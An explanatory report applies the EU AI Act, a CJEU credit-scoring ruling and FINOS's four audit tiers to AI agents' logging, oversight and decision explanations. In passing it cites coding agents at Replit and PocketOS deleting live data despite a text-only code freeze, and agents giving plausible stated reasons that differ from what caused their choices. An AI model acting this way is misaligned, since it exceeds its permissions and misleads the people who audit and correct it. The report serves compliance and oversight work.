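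Suppose the shop now lets customers pay for furniture in instalments, and the agent decides who qualifies based on their income and past payments. The agent is then evaluating people's creditworthiness, which is an Annex III purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give credit scoring for consumer loans as an example. An agent that only helps customers fill in the application, or handles complaints after a refusal, is outside the category.

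The shop's agent would still be classified as high-risk if a manager confirmed each decision, because its purpose would be the same. Dividing the work among several agents would not change the classification either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, and an agent that judges customers by their payment history almost certainly profiles them.

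If a supplier's documents and advertising present a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding credit decisions in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promotes that use. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, so a court could take a different view.

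### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date applies to the shop's instalment agent.

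Systems already on the market or in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a supplier can also keep selling units of the same type and model. So an instalment agent that the shop launches in November 2027 might be exempt for a while. It is unclear how long, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, and a company that rents its model has to replace it when the provider retires the old version.

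The starting date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A pre-amendment copy of the European Union's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus, read literally, does not change. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines these systems is among those postponed. The more natural reading is that the right has little practical effect before December 2027, although a customer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

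### Who has to do what

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. If the shop builds the instalment agent itself, it is probably both provider and deployer. If it buys the agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
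| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Build a system that can record events automatically (Article 12) | Monitor the system in use (Article 26) |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 19) | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so (Article 26) |
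| Explaining a decision | No direct duty to the customer | Explain it to the person affected (Article 86) |

The language model's provider has separate duties. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, points out in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* that a model provider's compliance work does not cover another company's agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, the agent's provider must get technical documentation from the model provider and take the model's known limitations into account. That documentation describes the model in general, so the shop can't use it to find out why the agent refused a particular customer.

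A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. If the shop bought a refund agent and then instructed it to decide on instalments, it would change the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties. Such a change would usually take a development project with conventional software, but a paragraph of new instructions and access to the payment records could be enough with an agent. The risk owner should therefore know who is allowed to edit the instructions.

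**Logging.** The European Commission's official text of *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 12 specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those records must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

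Everyone else has to work out which events are relevant. Nannini and colleagues list a draft standard for AI system logging that should eventually help. A default OpenTelemetry trace of the instalment agent would be hard to defend because it would not show whose data the agent read or what it decided. The shop would also need the model version, the instructions and the tool list to identify a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

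The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could easily be too short for credit decisions, because Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. A customer whom the agent refused credit in January could ask in September, after the shop had deleted the context it needed to answer.

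**Oversight.** Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A freeze like the one at SaaStr would not meet this standard because it existed only as text that the agent could ignore, though such a coding agent would not normally be high-risk. An approval screen that shows the manager too little to judge a payment would probably fall short too.

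Oversight has to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Nannini and colleagues suggest that software could choose the form of oversight for each action as it happens. At the shop, a routine instalment plan might go through automatically, while an application unlike any the agent had handled before would wait for a person. None of this requires anyone to know what caused the model's output.

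### What counts as an explanation in law

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused instalment plan might qualify, but Marco's refund would not, because the refund agent is not high-risk.

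The Act does not define a "main element". The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This test is sensible because someone contesting a refusal needs to know which facts counted against them, and a map of a model's hidden states would be little use for that.

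A ruling on the GDPR, which already gives people a right to information about automated decisions, offers better guidance. According to Data Protection Hub, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the agency had to do, according to the CJEU's press release.

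In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

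Whether a truthful account of procedure and inputs is enough depends on what made the decision. Suppose the instalment agent refuses a customer called Ana. The shop truthfully tells her that the agent received her income, address and a year of payments, compared them with the shop's written credit policy, and refused her application without a person reviewing it. This describes the agent's role well, but Ana still doesn't know how the agent used her data.

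A language model receives the credit policy as text and may not follow it, so the shop can't show which principle the model "actually applied" just by quoting the policy.

The shop can find out more by replaying the decision with changed data. Here are invented results for 100 replays of each version:

| Change to Ana's data | Refusals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96 |
| Income raised by half | 93 |
| One late payment deleted | 11 |

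The shop could now tell Ana that the late payment made the difference and that a higher income would hardly have helped. This is very close to the kind of explanation the Court described, and it requires no access to hidden states. So describing the procedure and inputs is probably not enough to explain a language model's decision, but it may well be enough when combined with tests of how changing those inputs affects the decision. The ruling concerned a credit score rather than an agent, and a later court could require more.

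The word "actually" also makes it risky to pass on the agent's own explanation. If the agent had written that Ana's income was too low, the explanation would have sounded reasonable, but the replays would have contradicted it. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's requirement that the information be concise and intelligible. Generated text nearly always is, so a company could meet this requirement while giving its customer a false reason.

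The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. If a manager had confirmed Ana's refusal, the shop might still have to explain it under Article 86, and would need a record of what the manager saw and did. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

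### FINOS's four tiers

FINOS, the financial industry's open-source foundation, publishes an AI governance framework that banks can adopt voluntarily. Its control MI-21, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, sets out what to keep about an agent's decisions in four tiers:

| Tier | What to keep | Recommended for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Zero data retention | Basic security events, and a written justification for keeping so little | Low-stakes work under human oversight, such as programming with code review |
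| 1. Basic flow reconstruction | Prompts, data sources, times, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate stakes, development and testing |
| 2. Explicit reasoning generation | Tier 1, plus reasoning generated before each tool call | Customer-facing decisions, regulated activities that require explanation |
| 3. Comprehensive audit trail | Tiers 1 and 2, plus full context, protection against tampering and live monitoring | High-risk transactions, fully autonomous systems |

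At a minimum, the company has to write an architecture decision record, a short document containing its risk analysis and the tier that applies to each use.

Tier 0 is reasonable when a leak would do more harm than a missing record, but the example of programming does not fit every coding agent. Reviewing code before release would not have stopped the Replit or PocketOS agents, because they deleted live data with direct commands. A coding agent with access to a production database belongs in a higher tier.

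The refund agent fits Tier 2 best, since it makes customer-facing decisions. One could also argue for Tier 3, because it issues refunds of up to 200 dollars without approval, or for Tier 1, because the amounts are small. The instalment agent clearly belongs in Tier 3.

Tier 1 records can help explain why an agent acted, because they include the prompts and data an engineer needs for replays. FINOS describes them as enough to reconstruct what happened, but not to show why. In the invented replays of Marco's refund, Tier 1 material alone was enough to find that the order of the list mattered. Tier 2 adds the agent's stated reasons, which are weaker evidence about causes than a replay.

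### Which demands a company can meet

MI-21 also has detailed guidance on what to document, mainly for Tiers 2 and 3. The evidence on traces, self-explanations and written reasoning suggests that a company can meet these demands to very different degrees:

| What to document | How far a company can do it |
| --- | --- |
| Input data, with sources and times | Fully, by recording |
| Tool calls, outcomes and human approvals | Fully, by recording |
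| Links between decisions by different agents | By recording, if identifiers survive each handoff |
| Why the agent selected a tool and rejected others | By recording the tools on offer; the reasons are generated text |
| Why it passed a particular parameter value | By generated text |
| How confident it was | By generated text, or by token probabilities if the provider supplies them |
| The complete reasoning behind a decision | Not at all if the provider hides the reasoning |

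Even the demands that recording can meet take work. For example, a company that switches on OpenTelemetry tracing with the default settings has not reached Tier 1. FINOS also warns that logs which only the operator can vouch for "satisfy the form of Article 12 record-keeping but weaken its purpose", and recommends records that a deployer or authority can check without access to the provider's systems. It lists hash chains among the suitable techniques, although a chain held only by the operator does not allow this independent check without an outside witness.

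The requirement about tools is to "document why specific tools were selected and why alternatives were rejected". This assumes that the model considered the alternatives and rejected them for reasons it can report. If the agent used `create_refund` because its parameters had more familiar names, it might still write, when asked for a reason, that `create_refund` was the faster way to help the customer and that `issue_refund` was unnecessary. The shop would then have a completed form with the wrong reason for the choice.

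Marco's refund shows the same problem with parameter values. A plausible reason for choosing order 4417 would meet FINOS's requirement but divert attention from the sequence of the list, which the shop could have changed.

A company that moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2 should also test its agent again, because the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons in advance can change what the agent does. FINOS cautions that Tiers 2 and 3 cost much more. At the shop, a 50-token reason for each of 6,000 daily tool calls would add 300,000 tokens a day, and the model would process many of them again in later rounds.

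The shop can truthfully meet the demand about tools in a few cases. If ordinary code chooses between the two refund tools by amount, that rule is the reason for the choice. When the model chooses, an engineer can replay a sample of calls with the tools reordered or reworded and record which changes affect the outcome. Replaying every call would be too expensive, but a sample would give an auditor better evidence than 6,000 untested sentences a day.

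FINOS says that when a provider hides the reasoning tokens, a company cannot capture the full reasoning however much it spends. According to FINOS, such a company "cannot achieve full Tier 3 compliance" and should document this in its architecture decision record. FINOS gives OpenAI's old o1 models as an example, but the limit now affects many more companies because Anthropic and OpenAI offer at most summaries of their current models' reasoning. A bank that rents one of these models for credit decisions therefore cannot fully reach Tier 3, the tier FINOS recommends for those decisions.

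The bank would not necessarily break the law. FINOS maps its tiers to the AI Act and states that Tier 3 directly satisfies Article 12, while Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. But Article 12 is about events and does not mention reasoning, so a bank with excellent logs and no readable reasoning could comply, and even a well-designed Tier 1 log might be enough. A Tier 3 trail would not guarantee compliance, because it could lack events relevant to the particular system.

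FINOS also acknowledges only the problem of missing text. MI-21 does not discuss whether the text a company captures matches what caused the decision. A bank that ran an open-weight model could store every reasoning token and claim full Tier 3, but the steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues showed that even complete and readable reasoning can leave out what caused a call. The architecture decision record should therefore state which reasoning the company cannot obtain and which stored reasons nobody has tested.
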